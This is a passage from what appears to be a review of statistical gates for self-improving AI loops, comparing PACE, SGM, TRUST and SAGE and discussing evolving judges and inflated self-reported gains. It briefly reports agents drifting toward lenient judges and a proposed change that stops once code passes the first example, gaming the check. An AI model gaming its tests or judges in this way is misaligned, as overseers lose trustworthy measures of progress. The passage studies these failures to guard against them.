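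This works like DAPO's filter on questions. The risk is that a criterion every report meets today may be needed later to catch a decline. *DR Tulu* reduces this risk by keeping an initial set of criteria, based on web searches, throughout training. Adding the evolving criteria improved average benchmark scores by up to 2 points over the initial set alone, a small gain that was still growing as training went on.

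In *DR Tulu* the criteria change but the judge doesn't. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, replace the judge too. Their system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and runs in stages:

1. One judge stays fixed for the whole stage and grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival judges and tests them against known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper.
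3. At the end of the stage, a rival takes over only if it scores higher on those known answers than the current judge.
4. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old judge, because they are no longer comparable with the new ones.

The third step screens judges against known answers. This prevents agents from drifting towards judges that give their work high scores, if the known answers are reliable and resemble the work the judge will grade.

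On a coding benchmark that already had tests, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks when an evolving code reviewer was added, compared with 75.0% with a fixed evaluator. All the scores reported for the evolved coding agents match whole numbers of tasks out of 28, so the gap may be only two tasks. The result is promising, but a gap that small doesn't establish that the reviewer caused the improvement.

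The gains were larger for writing scientific papers, which no program can score. A panel of four model-based reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the system's writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer developed with a fixed reviewer and a similar computing budget. One panel member came from the new system itself, but without it the rates were 42% and 26%. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 2% of the new writer's papers and another accepting 81%. No human reviewers read the papers, so their quality is unclear.

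Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias towards AI-written papers. A reviewer developed with fixed criteria accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate for human-written ones. The new system collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in the human dataset and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. It still matched the known human decisions 80% of the time.

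Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody measured whether they are. The method also assumes that every AI-written paper in the collection deserved rejection. If some were good, the reviewer learned to reject good work. Experts could easily check this by reading a sample of the collection before it is used.

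## Statistical tests for accepting a change: PACE, SGM and TRUST

A gate can accept a harmful change even when every score is correct, because the test cases may happen to favour it. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, give an example from an agent that writes short programs. A language model proposed a change that made the agent finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem description. On 40 validation problems, the change raised four scores, lowered two and left 34 the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so a greedy gate accepted it. On 300 held-out problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

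A four-to-two result is weak evidence, because six tosses of a fair coin give at least four heads 34% of the time. Several gates from 2025 and 2026 require stronger evidence. They differ mainly in which kind of error they limit.

### Many tests without a correction

If a laboratory tests 30 useless drugs and accepts any result with at most a 5% chance of arising by luck, it should expect one or two false successes. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence when they run many tests. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that greedy acceptance is also a long series of tests, but doesn't require this stronger evidence.

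Keeping any change that raises the score can let through far more than 5% of useless changes. Suppose a useless change alters the results of 8 of 40 test cases, each equally likely to improve or worsen. It passes if at least five of the eight improve, which happens 36% of the time. If 30 rounds each tested such a change, about 11 would pass.

A larger test set doesn't lower this rate, because exact ties become rarer and a change with no effect then passes almost half the time. More cases do reduce how much harm a change can do and still pass by luck, but only with the square root of their number, so halving that harm takes four times as many cases.

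Reusing the same cases every round adds to the problem. If each version of the agent always answers a case the same way, the number of acceptances is limited, because a score on 40 pass-or-fail cases can rise at most 40 times. But if the answers vary and the loop rescores the incumbent each round, the loop can keep replacing one version with another that is equally good forever.

The usual remedies are hard to apply here. Dividing the 5% equally among all the tests requires knowing in advance how many there will be, and using new cases every round requires a steady supply of labelled data.

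Even a simple margin filters out many edits that don't help. In an experiment that started from a strong prompt, Hamm and Zhang accepted any rise in the average on newly drawn cases, and 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain on a large test set. When they required a rise of at least one standard error, only 9 of the 39 accepted edits brought no gain. The final improvement was almost the same, at 3.4 points compared with 3.7 without the margin. A margin of two standard errors was too strict for a prompt with so little room to improve, and the final improvement fell to 1.3 points.

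### Comparing both versions on the same cases

Some test cases are much harder than others, and this variation can hide the effect of a change. Pairing removes the variation by running both versions on the same cases and comparing them case by case.

The support candidate and its incumbent answered the same 100 questions. Their verdicts differed on 15 and tied on the other 85. Treating 78% and 81% as results from two separate sets of 100 questions would give the 3-point difference a standard error of 5.7 points. Pairing the results by question reduces it to 3.9. Getting the same precision without pairing would take more than twice as many questions.

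The loop in Wang and Kong's decoy study at first ran for 30 rounds without accepting a change, even though average scores were rising, because it lacked a good comparison. An early scoring rule gave each text only a pass or a fail, which left too few possible values for a real gain to stand out. The gate also pooled the scores from all the texts, so differences in difficulty counted as noise. It treated one rise of 0.278 as inconclusive, although the p-value, the chance of a result at least that large from luck alone, was 0.045.

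Wang and Kong switched to a continuous score, compared the two prompts text by text, and applied a sign-flip test to the differences. If the prompts are equally good, each difference was just as likely to have the opposite sign. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as high as the real one. If five texts all improve, for example, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns gives an average that high, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. The loop's first accepted prompt had a p-value of 0.031 and raised the score by 0.833.

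Pairing may not explain all of the improvement. The model writing the prompts had been getting only lists of missing items, and its prompts became much better once it saw a complete example of a failed output.

### PACE's betting test

PACE, short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, turns the comparison into a gambling game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the cases one at a time, skipping ties. On each remaining case, the gambler bets half the current wealth that the candidate will win:

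- If the candidate succeeds where the incumbent fails, wealth is multiplied by 1.5.
- If the incumbent succeeds where the candidate fails, wealth is multiplied by 0.5.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss. The average multiplier is then at most (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of games ended that way, the average wealth would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, since wealth can't be negative in the other games, and that would break the limit on expected wealth. PACE therefore accepts a candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, because such a candidate has at most a 5% chance of getting there if it is no better than the incumbent. This bound is Ville's inequality.

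Seven straight wins give 1.5⁷ = 17.1, which isn't enough, but eight give 25.6, which is. With one loss, nine wins leave the gambler at 19.2, still short, and ten are enough at 28.8. Two losses require 11 wins, and three require 13. The support candidate, with nine wins and six losses, would finish at 1.5⁹ × 0.5⁶ = 0.60, less than the gambler started with.

The main advantage of betting is that PACE can check the result after every case and stop early. An ordinary 5% test is only valid if the engineer chooses the number of cases in advance and looks once, because every extra look gives a change another chance to pass by luck. In exchange for being able to stop early, PACE needs more evidence than a one-time test. The one-time test would accept after five wins and no losses, since a fair coin has a 3.1% chance of landing heads five times in a row.

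The size of the bet also affects which improvements the test can detect. When the gambler bets half, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the cases on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but running more cases usually won't help it pass. Smaller bets can detect such improvements, though wealth then takes longer to reach 20 when the improvement is large.

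### What the 5% limit covers

The limit applies to each candidate separately. If 30 useless candidates each had the full 5% chance of passing, a run would accept 1.5 of them on average, and 79% of runs would accept at least one.

With few cases, PACE's real risk of accepting a useless candidate is well below the limit. When only 11 cases differ, such a candidate passes 0.8% of the time. But a candidate that wins 80% of those cases passes only 34% of the time, even though it would be about 16 points better than the incumbent on a 40-case test set.

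The guarantee also assumes that the candidate hasn't benefited from earlier use of the same cases. If the model writing a prompt has seen eight failed cases and copies their answers into the prompt, the candidate gets its eight wins immediately. ZayxShawn has no proof that covers this reuse and relies on experiments.

### PACE's experiments

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school math problems while another model edited their prompts. The gates accepted or rejected each change based on 40 cases, and a separate audit measured the change on 120 cases. An accepted change counted as false if the audit found no gain.

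In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known large improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy gate accepted 3.4 changes per run, of which 42% were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement in each run. Accuracy still rose by 57 points with both gates. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 74 points with PACE and 54 with the greedy gate, but the greedy results varied so much across five runs that this difference may be due to chance.

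A paired test with a fixed number of cases did as well as PACE in both settings. PACE's practical advantage there was that it could stop early, which let it use about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate when both were run with the smaller model.

The planted instruction also made the task easy for a strict gate, since a 57-point gain produces plenty of wins. With a milder instruction, where the possible gain was about 18 points, the greedy gate achieved the full gain and PACE achieved 14 points. However, 17% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted were harmful.

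The other experiment offered no large improvement to find. The models answered with some randomness, as they often do in deployment, so their scores moved up and down between runs:

| Model size (parameters) | Greedy acceptances per run | False | Change in accuracy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

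PACE accepted at most one change across the three runs with each model, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started. The greedy gate's constant changes clearly came from noise, but it is less certain that they reduced accuracy, because the 3-point loss has a standard deviation of 7 points and the largest model lost nothing. A gate that rejected everything would also have done perfectly here, so this experiment doesn't test whether PACE wrongly rejects good changes.

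### SGM's limit for a whole run

PACE's risk of a false acceptance adds up over a run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate, SGM, that limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire run. SGM is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses statistical evidence instead of proof.

SGM starts with an error budget, such as 5%, and divides it among the tests. One possible schedule gives the k-th test a share of

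0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The shares are 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, and so on. The chance of any false acceptance can't exceed their sum, which never goes above 5% however long the run lasts.

The gate's threshold therefore rises with each test. In a betting test, the gambler's wealth must reach one divided by the test's share of the error budget, which is 40 for the first test, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. A gambler who bets half their wealth each time needs 10 straight wins to pass the first test and 19 to pass the tenth. Rejected candidates also use up the budget, so SGM first screens candidates on other data and tests only the promising ones.

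Wu and colleagues tested the gate in simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. In one, a system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program. A gate that relied on screening alone made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. SGM made none and finished with a slightly higher score, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but it needed nine times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each candidate also made no false acceptances and reached the same score as SGM with slightly fewer evaluations.

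In another set of simulations, which mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes, the share of runs with a false acceptance was 3.35–3.95% with separate tests and 0.15–0.20% with SGM. Nearly all the false acceptances that SGM prevented were of changes with no effect. SGM also missed more real improvements, and its final score was lower in all four versions of the simulation. For most loops this would be a bad trade, since changes with no effect do little harm.

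The shrinking shares make real improvements harder to accept. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level with up to 512 observations, but less than a 5% chance at the level used for the tenth test. Even the best possible test at that level, with the same data, would have accepted it less than 15% of the time.

SGM works well when improvements are large or data is easy to get. Wu and colleagues used it to train an image classifier, with 25,000 random draws from a pool of images for each decision. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, won 3,941 cases and lost 954, so the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development, but it won 401 cases and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would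 have added only 0.04 points. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level would have led to the same two decisions, so this run shows that the procedure works but not that the shared budget helps. Wu and colleagues now describe their older, longer training runs as exploratory because the evidence for some of the reported acceptances is unresolved.

### TRUST's falling threshold

TRUST, Gao and colleagues' gate, limits the share of accepted changes that are bad. One bad change is a smaller share of ten accepted changes than of one, so the gate can become less strict as it accepts more changes.

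In each round, TRUST sets a testing level

α = ρ · B · (R + 1)

and accepts the candidate if the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. B is the remaining error budget, R is the number of changes accepted so far, and ρ is the fraction of the remaining budget to spend this round. With neutral weighting, ρ is one divided by the number of rounds left. The round then uses up ρ · B of the budget, whether or not the candidate passes.

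With a budget of 0.30 and 30 rounds, TRUST's first level is 0.30/30 = 0.01, so the wealth must reach 100. This leaves 0.29 for 29 rounds, which again gives 0.01, so the threshold stays at 100 until the first acceptance. It falls to 50 after one acceptance, 33 after two, and 20 after four, which matches PACE's threshold. SGM's threshold only rises, so several early acceptances make later ones much easier under TRUST and much harder under SGM.

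Before each test, a language model can read the proposed change and the run's history, then adjust how much of the budget to assign to that change. A poor assessment may waste some of the budget but can't exceed it, so the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable judge, but its benefit is uncertain. In one comparison, final scores averaged 44.9% with the model's adjustments and 43.8% without them, a difference within the margin of error.

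### The tolerated loss

TRUST uses what medical researchers call a noninferiority test, which checks whether a candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent. Showing this is much easier than showing that the candidate is better, so TRUST's starting bar of 100 is not necessarily stricter than PACE's 20.

Under this test, even a tie is mild evidence for the candidate, because a version that was 10 points worse should lose more often than it wins. If the gambler bets a fraction η of the current wealth, the multiplier for each case is

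1 + η · (Y − u)/u,

where Y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With a tolerated loss of 10 points, u is (1 − 0.10)/2 = 0.45. For a bet of one half, a win multiplies wealth by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. TRUST runs four gamblers with bets of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% and averages their wealth, so it doesn't depend on choosing one good bet size.

The effect is large. The table gives the smallest number of wins that each gate would accept on 40 new pass-or-fail cases with no losses, using the settings from Gao and colleagues' experiments and neutral weighting for TRUST:

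| Gate | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 |
| TRUST, before any acceptance | 5 |
| PACE | 8 |
| TRUST with no tolerated loss, before any acceptance | 11 |
| SGM (Hoeffding version), first test | 13 |
| SGM (Hoeffding version), thirtieth test | 21 |

The Hoeffding version of SGM calculates the margin of error with a formula that makes very few assumptions about the scores. It requires a gain of about 32 points to accept a change in the first round and 52 points in the thirtieth, even when the allowed chance of a false acceptance somewhere in the run is as high as 50%.

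At these settings, TRUST formally guarantees that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more. This is weaker than the name suggests, because a run could accept five changes that each lower the true score by 9 points without violating the guarantee. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software that calls this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep".

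In practice, the choice of tolerance made an enormous difference. Gao and colleagues varied it on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles:

| Tolerated loss | Final gain | Accepted changes with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.0 points | none accepted |
| 5 points | 4.9 points | 0% |
| 10 points | 11.6 points | 10% |
| 15 points | 11.6 points | 58% |

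The jump in the last row occurs because a change that does nothing can pass. With a 15-point tolerance, 40 ties on new cases bring the average wealth to about 45, which is above the bar of 33 that applies after TRUST has accepted two changes. With a 10-point tolerance, 40 ties bring the average wealth to only about 9.

### The correction for reused cases

TRUST draws 40 cases each round from a pool of 200, so it soon starts to reuse them. By the tenth round, it has already used about 87% of the pool. Candidates may do better on reused cases simply because earlier results on those cases helped shape the candidates.

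To compensate, TRUST raises u for each draw by 0.01 times the chance that the case is an old one. This amounts to assuming that reuse makes a candidate look at most 2 points better than it is. If every case in a round is old, a candidate needs six wins instead of five to pass the first bar. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the share of accepted changes that brought no gain was 23% without the correction and 10% with it, although each figure comes from only five runs. A correction five times as strong cut the final gain from 11.6 points to 2.8.

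The guarantee holds only if the assumed 2 points is enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right value from data. One of their experiments suggests that reusing questions can do far more damage. In it, a greedy loop used the same 20 questions to write and judge its proposals. After ten rounds, the score on those questions had risen by 24 points, while the score on separate test questions had fallen by 2.

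In one of these rounds, the agent stored a question about a Lady Gaga album in its memory with the correct answer. This corrected its answer when the question came up again. But the agent also retrieved this memory for a test question containing the word "album", which pushed a source it needed out of its context. Across 100 test questions, 13 scores fell and none rose. Using separate questions for feedback and for the gate, as in Hamm and Zhang's four-way split, would prevent this more reliably than a small correction.

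### Six settings, five gates

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on three benchmarks with two models each. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, the reading test DROP and the programming test APPS. Every gate ran for 30 rounds with five repeats and judged each candidate on up to 40 cases. Averaged over the six settings, the results were:

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes with no gain | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall during a run (points) |
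|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| SGM (Bernstein version) | 0.0 | none accepted | 0% | 0.0 |
| SGM (Hoeffding version) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

TRUST accepted almost no changes that failed to improve results, but it finished only 1.2 points ahead of the greedy gate. Judging by the reported standard errors, the uncertainty in that difference is about 0.9 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six settings. PACE accepted even fewer non-improving changes than TRUST but finished slightly behind the greedy gate.

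So most of the greedy gate's mistakes probably did little lasting harm. Many had almost no effect, and later changes could repair some of the others. The 45.59% may also overstate the problem, because 300 test cases are too few to reliably distinguish a small gain from a small loss.

The case for TRUST rests more on stability. With the greedy gate, the score dropped at some point in the run to an average of 5 points below an earlier peak, and to 8.5 points below in the worst setting. If a team releases each accepted version immediately, its users experience every such drop. A team that releases only the final version has much less reason to use a stricter gate.

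TRUST's lead over PACE is better supported. Its gain was 2.4 points higher on average and higher in all six settings, and it accepted more of the real improvements. But the two tests weren't equally strict. PACE allowed each useless candidate a 5% chance of being accepted, while TRUST had a 30% budget and a 10-point tolerance, so a more lenient PACE might have done as well.

SGM accepted only three changes in 60 runs across both versions. This isn't surprising, given that each decision used 40 cases, while Wu and colleagues used 25,000 draws per decision for their image classifier.

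The starting agents also had serious planted faults. On HotpotQA, for example, the instructions told the agent to answer with the first title it saw and ignore everything after it. Correcting such a fault can produce a gain big enough to pass a strict test on 40 cases. A mature product may improve by only one or two points at a time, but TRUST's minimum of five wins out of 40 is a 12.5-point gain. A team working with such small improvements needs far more cases or has to accept more mistakes.

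### What sign tests leave out

The simplest statistical gate counts wins and losses. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test to SkillOpt, a system that repeatedly edits an agent's written instructions. This sign test calculates the probability that a fair coin, flipped once for each win or loss, would land heads at least as many times as the candidate won. For five wins and three losses the probability is 36%, so the result isn't convincing, whereas for eight wins and no losses it is 0.4%.

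The gate can also count a loss more heavily than a win. If breaking a working case counts twice as much as fixing a broken one, the candidate has to win significantly more than two thirds of the cases on which the versions differ. Another rule limits the share of working cases that a single edit may break.

Across five benchmarks and four models, *SAGE* had the highest final score in all 20 combinations and beat SkillOpt's greedy gate by 8.7 points on average. A version with the case-by-case comparison but no significance test gained 6.2 of those points, so the test added only 2.5. The scores have no error bars. Hu and Tang (2026) tested acceptance rules in a pre-registered study, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, and found no benefit over greedy acceptance across a whole run.

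Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate works only with pass-or-fail scores and ignores the size of a change. If a program used to pass one of five tests and now passes four, the case may still count as a failure for both versions, so the gate records a tie despite the improvement. Such coarse scoring helped stall Wang and Kong's loop. A signed-rank test, which gives bigger differences more weight, would suit graded scores better. The sign test's error limit also covers only one comparison, so, like PACE, it does not control the risk over a whole run.

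Another gap in PACE, SGM and TRUST, which Hamm and Zhang point out, is that their guarantees cover only the average score. A candidate that fixes 30 refund questions and breaks 10 cancellation questions would finish PACE's test with a wealth of about 187, above the required 20, even if half of all cancellation requests now failed. *SAGE*'s limit on broken cases could stop that edit, but its anchor is the incumbent, so smaller losses can still add up over successive edits. Hamm and Zhang's starting and best-so-far anchors guard against both kinds of loss.

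## How far a loop overstates its own progress: a pre-registered study

Lucky changes that pass a gate also inflate the loop's record of its own progress, because the loop reports the same scores that let them through. In some of Hu and Tang's runs, loops reported gains of more than 10 points when the system had not improved. Their study measures this overstatement as the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out cases, and tests several ways to reduce it.

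### The best of four equal candidates

Suppose four rewrites of a prompt would each get 70% of all possible questions right. A loop tests them on 16 cases, and they get 10, 11, 11 and 13 right. The loop picks the last one and records a score of 81%, although its real accuracy is 70%. The scoring was correct, but picking the highest score favors rewrites that got lucky on those 16 cases. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

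In this example, a score on 16 cases has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 16), or 11.5 points. The best of four such scores is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner looks about 12 points better than it is. With 16 candidates, the factor rises to 1.77 and the bias to about 20 points. With four candidates and 256 cases, the bias is about 3 points.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and e the standard deviation of the noise that differs from one candidate to the next. For four candidates tested on new cases, Hu and Tang's formulas are

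real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

expected overstatement = (1 − real share) · √(s² + e²) · 1.03.

If s is 6 points and e is 8, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the winner leads the group average by 10.3. Of that lead, 3.7 points (36%) are real and 6.6 are luck. Shrinkage corrects for the luck by multiplying the measured lead by 0.36. With 16 times as many cases, e falls to 2 points, the real share rises to 90%, and the overstatement falls to 0.7 points.

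These formulas describe the best candidate whether or not the loop accepts it. Among accepted changes, the bias is larger if most proposals do harm. Suppose a change makes the system 5 points worse and the noise is also 5 points. The change passes a greedy gate 16% of the time, and when it does, the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points even though the system got 5 points worse.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

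In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." Each round produced four rewrites. Under greedy acceptance, the best rewrite replaced the current instructions if it scored higher. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

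The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 cases and stayed the same throughout a run. Another 600 held-out cases measured the real gain. Each round, the model received four failures from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected the gate but not the feedback. This fixed a flaw in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, where a larger selection set also gave the model a wider range of failures to learn from.

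Hu and Tang ran each setting eight times, each with a different random seed. They wrote down five hypotheses in a dated plan, which they last changed 13 minutes before the first run. They disclose a small departure from ideal pre-registration: they finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 were complete.

In separate runs, the researchers scored every rewrite on held-out cases, including the rejected ones. On TREC, most first rewrites helped, which isn't surprising because the starting sentence contained so little information. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, so a gate that accepted rewrites at random would do a lot of damage.

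### Reported scores and real gains

The table shows the results for greedy acceptance. The gap is the final score on the selection set minus accuracy on the held-out cases, in points:

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 cases | Gap, 16 cases | Real gain, 256 cases | Gap, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
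| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 cases and 1 to 5 points with 256. This was the clearest of the five results, although the reduction on Banking77 was just short of statistical significance. On Banking77, the loops with 16 cases reported an average improvement of 12.5 points, but their real accuracy fell slightly.

Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but to no detectable improvement on GSM8K, where no loop gained much. The extra gain on TREC required 16 times as many evaluations in every round.

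The overstatement persists with a better model. Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an already competent instruction. With 16 cases, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but performance actually fell by 1.5. With 256 cases, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the actual gain was 4.6. Four of the eight seeds were added after the first results were in, so the sizes of these effects are less certain than in the main study.

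### The same bias in GEPA

GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, chooses its final prompt by its score on a validation set, which makes that set a selection set. Hu and Tang ran it with a fixed budget of 1,000 scored answers and compared the gain in validation score with the gain on held-out cases:

| Task | Reported gain, 16 cases | Real gain, 16 cases | Reported gain, 256 cases | Real gain, 256 cases |
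|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

These figures show that an engineer who judges progress by the validation score can be badly misled. Running longer made the overstatement worse on TREC. After 2,250 scored answers, the version with 16 cases showed a 45-point gain, but the real gain was 18.5 points. The figures don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

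GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set, apparently because more search made up for worse selection when the set was small. Smaller sets leave more of a fixed budget for search. After 2,250 answers, the version with 16 validation cases had collected 91 candidate prompts, compared with 9 for the version with 256.

MIPROv2, another optimizer, gives a cleaner comparison because it chose from nearly the same proposed instructions with either validation set. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation cases and 5.8 points with 16. On Banking77, it made no meaningful gain with either set.

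### Stricter gates over whole runs

Hu and Tang also tested three alternatives to greedy acceptance. The first was a sign test at the 5% level, like the one in *SAGE*. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the best candidate on half of the cases and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The third was a Bayesian gate, which shrinks each measured gain using results from earlier pilot runs and accepts the candidate if the shrunken gain is still positive. Averaged over the four settings, the results were:

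| Rule | Real gain, 16 cases | Harmful changes, 16 cases | Real gain, 64 cases | Harmful changes, 64 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.2 | 19 of 69 | 9.3 | 34 of 111 |
| Sign test | 2.0 | 0 of 3 | 7.7 | 5 of 28 |
| Select-then-confirm | 5.6 | 5 of 31 | 8.6 | 16 of 60 |
| Bayesian gate | 5.0 | 15 of 50 | 8.1 | 25 of 82 |

No alternative beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 cases, the Bayesian gate finished 2.1 points behind (95% interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead), so it is unlikely to offer a substantial benefit. To accept a change, the sign test requires at least five wins and no losses, a gain of 31 points on 16 cases. It accepted three changes in 32 runs.

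With 64 cases, the differences were much smaller, and there were exceptions. On GSM8K, the sign test gained 2.7 points while greedy acceptance lost 1.1, though with eight seeds the difference could be due to chance.

### A lucky incumbent is hard to beat

Greedy acceptance did better than its reputation suggests, and Hu and Tang propose an explanation they call lock-in. Suppose an incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 75% on the selection set by luck. The loop reuses the same cases, so a candidate with a true accuracy of 65% will usually score about 10 points lower than the incumbent and be rejected. The incumbent's inflated score acts as an unintended strict margin, blocking harmful changes but also some good ones. The effect is weaker if candidates are close copies of the incumbent, because their scores tend to be inflated on the same cases.

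Some of the evidence fits. In the second half of the runs with 16 cases, incumbents scored 13.6 points too high on average, even after correcting for the starting instruction's luck. Changes accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while the model for new cases gave 9.7.

A small experiment on TREC with 64 cases tested the idea more directly. When the loop drew new cases every round, it accepted 33 changes over three seeds, compared with 16 on reused cases, but its real gain was smaller, at 14.4 points against 21.3. This is surprising because drawing new cases is the standard advice against overfitting. However, the experiment used only three seeds, and the runs with new cases had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

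Lock-in is a plausible reason that greedy loops stop accepting changes, but the study doesn't establish it, because the loops may simply run out of good changes. The share of rewrites that looked better on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half of the runs. The share that improved true accuracy by more than 1.8 points, roughly the measurement error, fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%.

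### Why other studies favour statistical tests

ZayxShawn and Gao and colleagues both found clear benefits from testing changes before accepting them. Their findings conflict with Hu and Tang's less than they seem to, because the studies mostly measured different things. The clearest benefit of PACE and TRUST was fewer bad changes, not a higher final score. Hu and Tang's sign test also accepted far fewer harmful changes, but it rejected too many good ones to finish ahead.

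How well a strict test works depends heavily on the size of the available gains. The planted faults in the other two studies were large enough that even a strict test on 40 cases could detect a repair. In Hu and Tang's runs, the average first rewrite on TREC gained only 5 to 7 points, too little to distinguish from noise with 16 cases. ZayxShawn advises against PACE when real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

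How a loop scores the incumbent probably matters too. Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once on each case and stored the result, so an incumbent that scored high by luck kept that score. With 16 cases, greedy acceptance then made only about two changes per run. In ZayxShawn's experiment with somewhat random answers, rescoring the incumbent removed part of its lucky gain, and greedy acceptance made many more changes. TRUST also gives the incumbent a partly new score each round, because it draws different cases from its pool.

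Hu and Tang's data support this explanation. When they replayed single decisions on newly drawn sets of 16 cases, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian gate did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance, mainly because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44%. About 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful, nearly the same share as under greedy acceptance.

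Gao and colleagues also used newer models than the Qwen2.5 models in the main experiments of the other two studies. The most useful next experiment would run full loops with and without a test, in each case changing only whether the incumbent gets a new score. None of the three studies did this.

For now, a test makes most sense in a loop that keeps rescoring its incumbent. If the loop uses stored scores instead, a team would probably gain more from a larger selection set than from a test, unless the team releases every accepted change.

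### Gains from a model that never changed

Besides selection, noise in the evaluation can also create false progress. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation twice, with one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems. The model seemed to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. It was set to give its most likely answer, but its answers still varied because the server processes requests in batches. Sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

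With 128 answers per problem and a buffer zone between "solved" and "unsolved", the same model appeared to learn no problems and forget one. But a popular measure of new ability still showed false gains. It counts problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and the trained model solves at least once. By this measure, the untrained model gained 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved, each through one lucky answer.

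Requiring two correct answers seemed to fix the measure when the first comparison showed no false gains, but over 110 comparisons the false-gain rate was 5.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every result with an unchanged model more than once.

Some results remained after these controls. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, whereas self-training improved at most 2. On 1,163 problems chosen to be near the edge of the model's ability, one self-training method lost 88 problems that the model had been able to solve and a second lost 106, when noise alone would account for about 8. The second method's average score still rose by 5.6 points in the same run.

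In one reinforcement learning run, the training signal was misleading. The model's majority answers, which served as labels, went from 78% to 85% correct between two updates, while the share of test answers cut off for length rose from 47% to 96% because the model had started repeating itself endlessly.

### Improvement or more attempts

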